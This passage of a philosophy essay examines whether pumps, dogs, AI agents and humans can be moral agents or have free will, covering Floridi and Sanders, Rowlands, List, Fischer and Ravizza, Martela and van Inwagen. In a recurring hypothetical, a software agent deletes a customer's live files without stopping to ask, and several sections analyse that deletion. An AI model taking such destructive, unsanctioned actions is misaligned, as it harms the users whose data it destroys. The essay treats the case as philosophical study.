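After the third reading, the pump counts as evil. Free will doesn't affect this result, because the third reading is 4 units off target whether or not the state of the world in 1900 had already determined it. A nurse who dosed the patient by hand with the same results would also count as evil. Floridi and Sanders call this approach "mind-less morality" because it does not require an agent to have mental states, free will or responsibility.

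Choosing the numbers takes most of the ethical judgement. With a tolerance of 5, the same pump would be good. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people must use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. They also discuss an email filter, which counts as bad under one standard if it misfiles a single message, and under a more realistic one only if it misfiles more than a fixed percentage. The reason the threshold was crossed also makes no difference to the result. If the concentration reached 14 because a technician had typed in the wrong body weight, the pump would still count as evil, which here means little more than "a source of too much harm".

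Floridi and Sanders can accept that, because they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or bad if it is the source of it. It is responsible only if it also had the right sort of intentions. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both, which makes him accountable but not responsible. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine. Instead, they propose what they call censure, which means monitoring and modifying the machine, disconnecting it from other systems, or deleting it without a backup. Antivirus programs already treat infected files similarly. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) adds that engineers remain responsible for what they design.

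Floridi and Sanders say that animals, too, can be moral agents without showing free will, emotions or mental states. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, saves lives even though the search is only a game to it. The guard dog also qualifies, since it responds to its surroundings, acts unprompted and learns, and its bite would exceed any sensible tolerance for harm. But censure is harder to apply to dogs than to machines, because deleting the pump's program may harm nobody, whereas killing the dog harms the dog. What people may do to a dog that causes harm therefore depends partly on what they owe it as a moral patient.

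### Which level counts?

Floridi and Sanders reply to the objection that a machine can't be a moral agent because it isn't free. They say that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. This is a weak reply to an incompatibilist, who wants to know whether an agent could have acted differently given the entire past. As far as a tournament spectator can tell, Menace's next move is open, but physics may have fixed which bead the operator will draw. (Christian List's rereading of their account gives levels a larger part in defending free will.) But Floridi and Sanders don't need the reply. Their definition of a moral agent doesn't mention freedom, so it would apply to the pump even if the pump weren't free.

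Their reliance on levels causes more problems. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of a program with the designer's. If a fixed table that the program cannot modify controls everything it does, the user may be unable to tell the program from a human being, but the designer can. The paper concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

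Floridi answers that being able to trace an agent's behaviour to its designer at some level of description does not show that it isn't a moral agent. If it did, people might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that there are no moral agents, not even human ones. This is a good answer to the view that the most detailed description is always the right one, but it doesn't settle which description people should use when deciding how to treat something. If a company published the code of its email filter, the filter would stop being an agent for everyone who read the code, though the filter itself would not have changed. This hardly matters if "moral agent" just marks where some harm came from, but it would matter a great deal if anyone used the term to assign blame.

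### The dog on the highway

A vehicle hit a dog on a busy highway in Chile and left it unconscious in the road. Another dog wove through the traffic and dragged it to safety. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, retells the story from Rowlands's book *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012). A threshold function could count the rescue as good because it reduced harm, but Rowlands is interested in what motivated the rescuer.

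*¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, an article by Rowlands (2012), argues that in animals, the moral considerations that motivate a moral subject take the form of emotions. Rowlands uses an example about his dog Hugo, who likes to chase squirrels, to answer the objection that a dog can't have a moral emotion because it has no concept of good or bad. Hugo may have no concept of a squirrel, only of something like "the chaseable thing". But if there is a squirrel in the tree, Hugo is right that the chaseable thing is up there. People can use their own sentence about a squirrel to explain what Hugo does without supposing that Hugo could think it.

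Rowlands treats emotions in a similar way. The rescuing dog's distress was appropriate only if its companion's suffering was bad. Rowlands takes this to give the distress moral content, even though the dog could not have formed the thought that the suffering was bad.

He adds that the animal's sensitivity to good and bad must come from a reliable mechanism. A dog that dragged another off the road because the other dog smelled of sausages would have done good only by luck. Simoneau-Gilbert mentions that the philosopher Susana Monsó has suggested this mechanism could be a biological process through which social mammals detect the movements and emotions of others.

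### Why reflection does not give control

The traditional objection is that the dog had no control over its compassion. Humans can ask whether a motive is a good one and decide whether to act on it. According to this objection, "ought" applies only to motives that someone can control in this way.

Rowlands compares two imaginary people, Myshkin and Marlow, in a passage that *Animal Morality* (Schrynemakers, 2022) quotes. Myshkin has kind feelings and acts on them but cannot examine them, which makes him "a bobbing cork on a sea of motivations". Marlow can examine his motives and choose between them, so he seems to have control that Myshkin lacks.

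Rowlands finds this picture tempting but thinks it is mistaken. Marlow's examination of his motives is also a process in his mind. His surroundings or other influences he isn't aware of may push him to approve one motive and reject another, just as compassion pushes Myshkin. To control these judgements, Marlow would have to examine them too, and the same question would arise about whether he controls that examination. Adding more levels of reflection never produces control if there was none to begin with. Rowlands calls the belief that reflection can do this "the miracle-of-the-meta".

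If he is right, anyone who says that Myshkin's motives can't be moral because he doesn't control them must say the same about Marlow's. Rowlands prefers to say that motives can be moral without control. What the rescuing dog ought to do depends on reasons outside it, such as the suffering of the other dog in the road. Even if the past and the laws of nature made the rescue inevitable, compassion was still the right response to that suffering.

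Rowlands also asks readers to imagine Hitler in a world where determinism is true and therefore nobody is responsible for anything. According to Delon, Rowlands thinks people might reasonably refuse to blame Hitler in that world, but would find it very strange to say that his motives had nothing to do with morality. This seems right, and it is a strong reason to think that we could still judge motives if determinism were true. It is weaker evidence about animals, because Hitler understood what he was doing. To cover beings that understand less, Rowlands uses the case of two ten-year-old boys in England who planned and carried out the murder of a small child. He thinks they were too young to be responsible, yet their motives were plainly evil. Delon suggests that people may judge children's motives partly to turn the children into responsible adults, which is not a reason to judge a dog's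 motives.

Rowlands holds that most humans are responsible because they understand what they are doing and what is likely to follow, and can evaluate the consequences. In an interview, IAI's *Animal Morality*, he dismisses the medieval practice of putting animals on trial as silly. Elsewhere he imagines a court condemning a pig called Babe to death for stealing turnips. He thinks it would be no less silly to flog her on the grounds that she was only partly responsible. He also suspects that saying she is responsible but should not be punished leaves very little of the idea of responsibility.

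### Moral agency by degrees

Others say instead that animals are moral agents to a limited extent. In *Moral agency in other animals* (2006), Paul Shapiro argues that moral agency comes in degrees and does not require a grasp of moral principles, so many animals have some moral agency and some limited obligations. According to Simoneau-Gilbert, Shapiro holds animals responsible only for actions they can morally understand to some degree. An animal that can care for others and recognise their suffering, but hurts one of them for no good reason, may deserve blame. Shapiro suggests that a dog could have a duty not to attack the people it lives with, and perhaps a minimal duty to protect them from intruders. If so, the guard dog may have been trying to do its duty when it bit the visitor, and been mistaken about the facts.

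Shapiro therefore keeps acting morally and being responsible together, and allows that both can come in small amounts. Simoneau-Gilbert separates the two, as Rowlands does, but she calls some animals moral agents. Her thesis begins with a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys could get food by operating a device that also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Most held back, and one refused to eat for five days and another for twelve. She argues that coming to feel another animal's distress can give an animal access to the fact that suffering is bad, even without the concept of badness or any wish to help.

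She also thinks that Babe's trial confuses moral responsibility with legal responsibility. This criticism is fair, because parents can hold a child partly responsible for a broken window by making him help clear up the glass, without punishing him harshly. Simoneau-Gilbert tentatively suggests that people might be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible for some of their actions. If that means scolding a dog so that it behaves better, Rowlands's examples do little to rule it out. They count more strongly against the idea that a dog could deserve a penalty.

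### Free choice and moral understanding

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma defends the premise that Rowlands and Floridi and Sanders reject. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, he argues that being a moral agent just means being accountable for one's behaviour, by which he means morally responsible. This requires two capacities. The first is the capacity to choose freely, which requires at least that a being directly cause what it does. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry doesn't freely choose what he does next. The second is knowledge of right and wrong. A moral agent must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles such as the wrongness of harming people without good reason, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases.

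The guard dog probably fails the second test whether or not determinism is true. Determinism doesn't obviously stop a being from passing the first test, at least in this minimal form, since a choice with earlier causes can still directly cause an action. Dogs and present-day pumps therefore fail Himma's criteria mainly because of what they don't understand.

Floridi and Sanders reply that such critics treat every question about what an agent should do as a question about who is responsible. Parents evaluate what small children do long before the children are responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders also go through sixteen ethical guidelines in a professional code for computer scientists, and find that all but one, the duty to improve public understanding, would make sense for an artificial agent. Himma could answer that such guidelines are specifications for engineers to meet. In the case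 of the pump, it is hard to see what practical difference this would make. Rowlands has a better answer for animals and people. The drugged man may be blameless, but if his rage is aimed at hurting someone, it is still a bad motive to act on.

Himma also thinks that both capacities require consciousness, because praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame. This is a separate question from determinism, since a conscious being's choices could be determined and an unconscious machine's could be random. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agents need not be conscious, but keeps a stricter definition than Floridi and Sanders, requiring moral agents to be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport accordingly, without the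 belief feeling like anything. Semler argues that the capacities a moral agent needs, including moral understanding, can likewise exist without felt experience. If Semler is right, the software agent's lack of feelings would not by itself rule out moral agency, though the agent would still have to understand why deleting the customer's files was wrong.

### Another kind of control

Schrynemakers agrees with Rowlands that reflecting on a motive does not by itself give anyone control over it, but thinks Rowlands gives up on control too quickly. On the agent-causal view, a free agent has a basic power to start an action without anything making it do so. Schrynemakers argues that an agent can use this power unconsciously. People choose their exact path home, or how to swing a bat, without being aware of making a choice, and it seems to them that they could have acted slightly differently.

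The dog on the highway could have had this kind of control. Fear gave it a reason to leave its companion, and concern gave it a reason to help. It had to "decide" when to run into the traffic, how long to keep pulling, and whether to continue as a truck approached. In Schrynemakers's view, the dog selected among its motives without being aware of them as reasons. Because it could have done otherwise, at least in how hard it tried, an "ought" applies to what it did. It still isn't responsible, because responsibility requires choosing consciously among reasons one understands.

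Schrynemakers's view makes animal morality depend on a kind of control that Rowlands's account does not require. If physics determines everything a dog does, then on this view the dog has no control and the rescue was not a moral act. The examples are also weak evidence for such control, because an unconscious process that selects one path home would feel the same to the walker whether or not earlier events determined its result.

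Schrynemakers identifies a real weakness in Rowlands's account of humans. If Marlow's surroundings control his judgements just as feelings control Myshkin, it is unclear why understanding should make Marlow responsible. Rowlands could say that responsibility requires only understanding, but then he must explain why someone deserves blame for judgements he can't control. If he couldn't explain this, his case for moral subjects would survive, since it doesn't depend on anyone being responsible, but he would lose his reason for separating humans from beings that are only moral subjects.

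### Agency in name only

Some critics suspect that a being without responsibility is a moral agent in name only. Delon turns this suspicion into a dilemma for Rowlands. On theories descended from Strawson's, people are responsible for actions that express good will, ill will or indifference. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Many philosophers think he deserves praise anyway, because he responds to what makes the action right. Researchers saw an elephant, Grace, trying to help the dying matriarch of another family. If Grace acted from real moral concern, these theories seem to make her responsible, just like Huck. If she didn't, then calling her a moral subject means much less than it appears to.

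Some philosophers hold that blame, but not praise, requires the ability to do otherwise, which would allow people to praise Grace without blaming orcas that torment baby seals. Delon points out that Rowlands can't use this defence, because Rowlands denies that moral evaluation depends on control. Delon also worries about what would happen if people came to see animals as wrongdoers. In one set of studies, participants gave less moral standing to animals they saw as harmful, regardless of how intelligent or sentient the animals were.

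As Delon acknowledges, the dilemma applies only if some such theory of responsibility is correct. Distinguishing the senses of responsibility also makes it much weaker. Grace may well be responsible in the sense that her action expressed concern, which makes it reasonable to admire her. It doesn't follow that she deserves a reward, or that an orca deserves to suffer. Rowlands could concede that animals can be responsible in the first sense and still deny that they deserve reward or suffering, but he would then have to give up his claim that praise is out of place.

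The charge is more damaging to Floridi and Sanders. They say recognising artificial moral agents would stop people from searching endlessly for a human to blame. But Brey (2014) proposes calling artefacts with moral implications "moral factors", without attributing agency to them, and a hospital could do the same with its dosing pump. It would still record the reading of 14, make the same repairs and have the same reason not to invent a culprit. A record of the outcome would leave out something important in the case of the dog in Chile, however. If Rowlands is right about its motives, the dog ran into the traffic because another dog was in trouble, and people have reason to admire that even if the state of the world in 1900 had already determined that it would.

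## The view that determinism is no obstacle and randomness no help

Rowlands, Floridi and Sanders avoid the question of whether beings have free will by arguing that conduct can be right or wrong without it. Compatibilists instead hold that a being can have free will even in a deterministic world. Many of them add that indeterminism would not help. If a random event in the guard dog's brain made it bite, the bite would be no more up to the dog than if it had been determined.

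Most philosophers lean this way. In a 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Free will*, 59.16% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83% libertarianism and 11.21% the view that there is no free will. In a separate comparison with 2009, which covers a different group of respondents, compatibilism rose from 59.08% to 62.81%. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, still relies on the 2020 survey. The survey asked about free will in general, though, and compatibilists disagree about what free will is. Some of their definitions are much easier for a dog or a program to meet than others.

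### Dennett's intentional stance

List starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the intentional stance credits it with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Nobody could work out from the guard dog's neurons that it will run to the gate when the latch clicks, but a handler can predict this nearly every time by assuming that the dog believes someone is coming in and wants strangers kept out.

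For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the stance to describe AI systems precisely without making large philosophical claims about their minds. List thinks Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a thing is an agent, rather than as what makes it one, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

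Dennett also argued that being a mechanism doesn't rule out free will. Of the roughly hundred trillion cells in a human body, he wrote, "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else." If mechanical parts ruled out free will in the software agent, they would rule it out in its customer too. This answers one objection to free will in machines, but it gives no reason to think that any machine has it.

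### Three conditions for free will

According to List, a being has free will if and only if it has intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He wants a definition that fits the distinctions people already make. A court treats a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, and the judge doesn't ask whether the planner could have broken the laws of nature or controlled his own upbringing.

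*Intentional agency* means acting towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. A belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how things are to be, or a ranking of different ways they could be. The dog seems to qualify easily. Whether language models qualify is disputed. Critics call them "stochastic parrots" whose output merely fits the statistics of their input, and the same model may give inconsistent answers to different users. List cites a reply by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might still come to have beliefs, since an accurate picture of the world is useful for predicting what people write about it. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. That is some evidence of representation but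 much weaker evidence of desire, since an atlas also represents places and has no desires.

*Alternative possibilities* are the courses of action that an agent could take. List argues that every agent has them. To explain why a woman voted for one party, a political scientist assumes that she had several to choose from and picked one by comparing them in light of what she wanted. The customer who lost her files likewise wants to know why the agent deleted them instead of stopping to ask.

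The philosopher Gideon Rosen objects that the explanation may need only options that the agent *believes* it has. List replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that decision theorists have separate terms, such as "consideration sets", for the options an agent pays attention to, which suggests that they take the full range of options to be real. This is good evidence of how decision theorists talk, but an option can be real in a weaker sense than incompatibilists require. A chess move, for example, can be a real option in the sense that the rules allow it.

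*Causal control* means that the agent's mental states make the difference to what it does. For a mental state to be the difference-making cause of an action, two counterfactuals must be true:

1. If the agent had not been in that mental state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had been in that mental state in other, similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

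Suppose the guard dog bit the visitor because it wanted him out. Without that desire, it would not have bitten him, and with the same desire on another afternoon, it would have bitten another visitor. Both counterfactuals are true, so the dog had causal control. Now suppose the visitor trod on its paw and it bit him by reflex. It would have bitten him even if it had been delighted to see him, so the first counterfactual is false. Finally, suppose the software agent deleted the live files because it mistook them for spare copies. It too had causal control if it would have left the files alone without that mistake, and would make the same deletion in a similar folder after the same mistake.

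List accepts that neurons carry out whatever the dog does, but he thinks the dog's exact neural state is too fine-grained to be the difference-maker. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, the dog would have been in a different exact state and would still have bitten. So the first counterfactual is true of the desire but false of the exact neural state. This is his answer to sceptics who say the neurons alone caused the bite. The same reasoning applies to a program and the billions of operations in the circuits that run it.

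### A fork at one level and none at another

Determinism threatens the second condition. If the complete physical state of the yard settled that the dog would bite, only one course of action was open to it. Some compatibilists respond by reading "it could have done otherwise" as "it would have done otherwise if it had wanted to". List thinks this weakens the idea of free will too much, and that a free agent must sometimes have more than one course of action actually open to it. His own solution uses levels of description to decide what an agent is able to do, whereas Floridi and Sanders used them to decide what counts as an agent.

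Suppose the dog is at a fork in the path and, for simplicity, could be in only two complete physical states, or microstates, *a* and *b*, which differ in the firing of a few neurons. Physics gives each microstate exactly one successor, so the dog goes left from *a* and right from *b*.

A handler would say that the dog has heard a noise, wants to find out where it came from and hasn't yet turned. This description is true of the dog in both microstate *a* and microstate *b*, so the dog's state at the level of agency is the set {*a*, *b*}.

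| State held fixed | Level | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Physical | Left |
| *b* | Physical | Right |
| {*a*, *b*} | Agency | Left or right |

A system is deterministic at a given level if each of its states at that level allows only one next state at that level. The dog is deterministic at the physical level, because *a* and *b* each lead to only one result, but not at the level of agency, because {*a*, *b*} leads to two. List draws a larger model, with six moments and up to three microstates for each higher-level state, in which the higher-level histories branch even though the microscopic ones never do.

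Physics can also be indeterministic while an agent has only one option. Suppose chance decides whether the dog's brain enters microstate *c* or microstate *d*, but the dog goes left from both. List therefore holds that indeterminism in physics is neither necessary nor sufficient for alternative possibilities at the level of agency. In his view, we should consult the best theories of behaviour, not physics, to find out whether a dog or a person has options. He calls his position "compatibilist libertarianism" because he demands alternative possibilities, as libertarians do, but thinks they can exist in a deterministic world.

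### Coins and roses

A tossed coin also has alternative possibilities in this sense, because the description "spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails. But if physics is deterministic, the coin's exact position and spin already fix how it will land, and nobody would say the coin is free to land either way.

Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will (& 2)* (2019) makes a similar objection using the example of a rose. The laws of botany allow a bud to open in several ways, but the bud is also always in one exact microstate, which determines the next microstate and therefore how the flower looks. In a deterministic world, only one course of events is possible at any level, and the laws of botany are too incomplete to identify it. Similarly, the dog at the fork is in the state {*a*, *b*} only because it is in *a* or in *b*. If it is in *a*, it will go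 left, and describing it less precisely does not make it possible for it to go right.

List replies that this objection repeats something he has already granted, that the physical level is deterministic. Whether the level of agency is deterministic depends on which agency-level states can follow which, and the definition doesn't mention microstates. He adds that there may be no bottom level to appeal to. He and Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism without contradiction. In such a world, asking whether things are deterministic would make sense only with respect to a particular level.

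He is right about the definition, but an incompatibilist still asks what the dog could have done given *everything* that was true at the time, including that it was in *a*. The endless series doesn't help much either. If any level beneath the dog's choices is deterministic, the dog's actual state at that level determines which way it goes, which is enough for the incompatibilist's objection.

The toy model does support a more limited claim. When the handler says the dog "could have backed off", he may mean that a dog with this training, in this mood, hearing that command, is able to back off. Microphysics doesn't refute him, because he is talking about all the microstates that fit that description. He needs this kind of possibility when he decides whether more training is worth the trouble. Someone who thinks the dog deserves to suffer for the bite might need the other kind, in which this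 dog could have backed off even with every neuron in the same state.

### The thermostat and the chess computer

List has a quicker way to exclude the coin. Branching meets only one of his three conditions, and a coin has no goals and no intentions that control how it lands. A thermostat is harder to exclude. Someone could say that it "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" it at 20 degrees and "chooses" to switch on the heating. A chess computer goes through the legal moves and picks the highest-scoring one, which looks even more like a choice.

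List ascribes free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. Otherwise, he regards the ascription as an over-interpretation. This test excludes both the thermostat and the chess computer. A sensor and a switch fully explain what the thermostat does, and a rule that assigns one move to each board position is enough to explain the chess computer's play. The 2024 draft of List's paper set a stricter test, requiring the agent's point of view to be "explanatorily indispensable". The final version requires only good explanatory reasons, though indispensability remains his main ground for ascribing free will to people.

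List illustrates that ground with two taxi rides. He asks one driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross. Both times he arrives. It would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common, since the brains, engines and streets differ. But the explanation is easy once each driver counts as an agent who understood the request and had a reason to fulfil it. Something similar is plausible for the guard dog, which can reach an intruder by any of a dozen routes, and for the software agent, if it can pursue the same goal, a tidy folder, through many different sequences of commands.

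The chess computer is a harder case than List suggests. Nobody could write out a rule that covers every position one by one, so in practice the rule has to be "play whichever move scores best", which refers to the program's goal again. List acknowledges this possible objection. If it succeeds, the chess computer and the software agent differ only in degree. He can accept that, since he thinks judgements of free will may come in degrees anyway, but the thermostat is then easier to dismiss than the chess computer.

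His test also depends on what people are able to explain. If engineers found a short account of every deletion in terms of the agent's circuits, then on Dennett's definition the agent might stop being an agent at that moment. On List's version the engineers would only have lost some of their evidence, and they would have to decide whether the agent had ever been free or whether two good explanations were both true. Human beings face the same risk. List concedes that if the best theories of human behaviour were deterministic at the level of beliefs and choices, they would refute the kind of free will he defends, so he makes human freedom depend on the future of psychology instead of physics.

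### Why randomness doesn't help

Mapping Ignorance's second objection is that the rose would not be free even if how it opens were undetermined. If nothing in its botanical state settles how it opens, then it opens the way it does by chance. Philosophers call the corresponding worry about people the problem of present luck. If a man's whole psychological state is compatible with both telling the truth and lying, it is hard to see why his lie is his doing and not an accident.

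List answers that having an option is different from being subject to chance. He dislikes alcohol, so in restaurants he always orders something else, and his friends can predict it. The wine is still available to him, and he leaves it because he doesn't want it. He argues that an agent's choice is its own when the agent endorses what it does, something else was possible, and its intention makes the difference to what it does.

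The second counterfactual shows why randomness tends to reduce an agent's control. Suppose an engineer connects the software agent to a device that counts radioactive decays, so that the agent deletes a folder only when the count is even. In two runs it mistakes live files for spare copies, but it deletes them only in the first. Its beliefs and aims no longer reliably lead to the action, so it has less control than before, and customers would find it no easier to blame.

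The same point creates a difficulty for the toy model. By construction, the dog has the same desires and beliefs in *a* and *b*. So when it goes left, no fact about it at the level of agency explains why it didn't go right. List could add a preference for the left-hand path to the description. But if that preference controls what the dog does, nearly every microstate that fits the new description must lead left, and the few that lead right begin to look like slips. The better the agent's reasons explain its choice, the less the remaining openness seems to contribute. Other compatibilists conclude that free will doesn't require such openness.

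### Free but not responsible

List thinks it's plausible that great apes, and perhaps other complex animals, have free will as he defines it. He doesn't try to settle whether any existing AI system has it, but he sees no barrier in principle. If an AI system did have free will, its free will would belong to the whole choice-making system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person's free will doesn't belong to the brain as a physical organ.

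List also answers two common objections about machines. The first is that programs act only when someone prompts them. The software agent does nothing until a customer gives it a task, but a hibernating animal is inactive for months and is still an agent. The second is that machines may not be conscious. List treats consciousness as a separate matter, because his three conditions concern what an observer can explain from outside, whereas consciousness concerns what a being's life is like from within.

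On List's view, none of this makes an ape or a program responsible, because responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral cognition, which non-human animals largely lack. He thinks AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility. He would therefore say that determinism does not excuse the guard dog, but that its lack of moral understanding exempts it.

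List says little about what moral cognition involves, so his account does not answer the most important question about the dog and the program. Philosophers who base responsibility on responsiveness to reasons say more about it.

### Responding to reasons

When the reformer Martin Luther refused to take back his criticisms of the Catholic Church, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Dennett accepted that this was true and still thought that Luther acted freely, because the refusal was so thoroughly his own. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza agree with Dennett that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, and they argue that people can be responsible even if determinism removes them all.

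A type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 makes this easier to accept. Suppose someone secretly fits the builder's apprentice with a device that will force him to leave the gate open if he shows any sign of shutting it. He leaves it open out of laziness, so the device never does anything. He couldn't have shut the gate, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the device.

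Fischer and Ravizza look instead at the process that produced the action, such as the apprentice's ordinary way of making up his mind. They hold that process fixed, vary the reasons and ask what would happen. They say the process must be *receptive*, which means it picks up reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones. It must also be *reactive*, which means that in at least some cases where the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, it leads the agent to do so for that reason. The process must also be the agent's own, which requires agents to have come to see themselves as fair targets for other people's praise and blame. If the apprentice would have shut the gate on hearing that a toddler was playing outside, the process that led him to leave it open out of laziness is reactive. Reactivity depends on what he would do in other circumstances, so determinism doesn't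 rule it out.

If the guard dog usually backs off on command, then what moves it does react to something. If it also relaxes when the handler greets a stranger warmly, and stays alert when the stranger climbs over the wall, it is receptive to a range of considerations in a sensible pattern. It is more doubtful that the dog responds to moral considerations. We would have to know whether it would let go *because* the visitor was in pain, with no command to obey and no reward to expect. The restraint that dogs show in play doesn't settle this. It is also hard to imagine a dog seeing itself as a fair target for blame, beyond learning what makes its handler shout.

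The software agent is easier to test, because engineers can restore a saved copy of the situation and run it again with one thing changed. Suppose the agent deletes the files in 90 of 100 unchanged runs, in 5 of 100 runs with a note that the files are the only copies, and in 60 of 100 runs with a note that a hospital needs the files to treat its patients. It would then be responding strongly to information about copies, but less consistently to what is at stake for other people. The engineers would still have to reword the notes in many ways to check that the agent wasn't just reacting to the word "hospital". *Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) likewise makes responsiveness to reasons, along with the alignment of values, central to whether deterministic systems such as language models can be morally responsible.

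Results like these would also help distinguish a factual mistake about the files from something closer to indifference, which an agent would show if it kept deleting them after learning whom the loss would hurt. But even an agent that responded well to moral reasons might fail the ownership condition, and its apology would be weak evidence that it met that condition.

This test has an advantage over List's because it doesn't depend on whether anyone could have explained the deletion differently. Incompatibilists object that what a process *would* do with other reasons is irrelevant if the past had already determined which reasons it would encounter and how it would react to them. Free-will sceptics extend this objection with cases in which someone else has designed the agent to reason exactly as it does.

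### Voyager and the drone

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, has concluded that two AI agents meet the three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes them as Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela argues that people need to assume such agents have free will to understand how they work and predict what they will do. He thinks this applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

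Martela says some AI agents have "functional free will", which he contrasts with physical free will. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he favours the functional notion because nobody can observe anything "from the inside". List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but rejects the contrast, since it could suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, so there is no physical version of it.

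Martela's argument depends on the word "need". Voyager writes short programs to act in the game, runs them, uses the errors to revise them and stores the ones that work. An engineer can explain much of its behavior by describing that loop, without mentioning free choice. Goals are much more useful for explaining why Voyager looked for iron instead of wood. That makes the intentional stance worth taking, which may be enough for List's final version of the test, but it doesn't show that we need the stance. The drone is fictional, so it can illustrate what the conditions imply but isn't evidence that a real machine meets them.

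Martela says that free will is a key condition for moral responsibility, though not a sufficient one, and that responsibility may move from an AI system's developer to the system itself. He therefore wants developers to know enough moral philosophy to give their systems a moral compass.

### The critique from Tehran

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran think this is a mistake. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's conditions capture only functional autonomy, which is the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without a human in control at each moment. If people call this free will, developers can say the system made the decision and they didn't, which the paper calls "algorithmic responsibility evasion".

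*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* proposes three levels instead:

- Functional autonomy is the lowest. A self-driving car has it, because it can change its route to get to its destination.
- Strong free will adds the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values. The paper holds that this requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing matters to a being that feels nothing.
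- Moral responsibility adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

The paper places every present AI system at the lowest level, so all responsibility for what they do stays with humans.

Some of these objections don't apply to List's view. According to the paper, List rejects emergence and treats talk of beliefs and goals as a convenient summary, but he describes free will as an emergent phenomenon and mental states as real causes. He also doesn't claim that his three conditions are enough for responsibility. The paper also cites experiments on when people are willing to say that a robot has free will, but these are better evidence of how people use the words than of what free will requires.

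By the proposal about goals, the software agent and the guard dog might both lack strong free will. The agent can find a new way to tidy a folder, but it would be surprising if it came to think that tidiness wasn't worth pursuing. The dog can change how it keeps strangers out without asking whether to keep them out. It might therefore lack strong free will even though it probably has feelings, and some humans who rarely question their aims would be borderline cases. According to the paper, a being couldn't revise its values without feeling anything, but Semler's argument that moral agency doesn't require consciousness suggests that it might.

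The worry that people will evade responsibility by blaming machines is serious, but denying that machines have free will is an unreliable way to address it. A company can be at fault for an accident even when one of its employees freely chose to cut corners. A handler who leaves a half-trained dog loose in a yard where visitors are due cannot escape blame by proving that the dog chose to bite. Similarly, a firm that gave a careless AI agent the power to delete live files could not clear itself by proving that the agent had free will.

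## The view that agency needs an open future

Incompatibilists hold that a free agent must have more than one course open to her, given everything that has happened so far, whereas compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events had settled it. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, pictures decisions as forks in the road of time. In his example, Jane is deciding whether to tell all or keep deceiving someone, and she has free will on this occasion if she is able to do either. If determinism is true, only one of her options is consistent with the past and the laws of nature.

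If it is already true that Jane will confess, that doesn't by itself show that she lacks free will, because it can be true even if she is able to do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes the tempting mistake of inferring that she must confess because it is already true that she will. An incompatibilist therefore has to explain what determinism adds to the existence of truths about the future.

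### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's answer, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), is that determinism makes our acts the consequences of things that are not up to us. His argument uses the phrase "no one has a choice about it" in a special sense. Sider, in *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*, explains that a truth is unalterable in this sense if nothing anyone has ever been able to do might have resulted in its being false. Suppose that the handler let the guard dog loose this afternoon. The argument then runs roughly like this:

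1. If determinism is true, the state of the world in the time of the dinosaurs and the laws of nature together entail that the handler let the dog loose.
2. No one has a choice about what logically entails what.
3. No one has a choice about the state of the world in the time of the dinosaurs.
4. No one has a choice about the laws of nature.
5. If no one has a choice about certain truths, or about the fact that something else follows from them, then no one has a choice about that something else. (This is the premise that compatibilists most often reject.)
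6. Therefore, if determinism is true, no one had a choice about the handler's letting the dog loose.

Uzquiano, in *The Consequence Argument*, calls the core idea a transfer of powerlessness. The handler has no power over the dinosaurs or the laws of nature, and so has no power over anything that follows from them.

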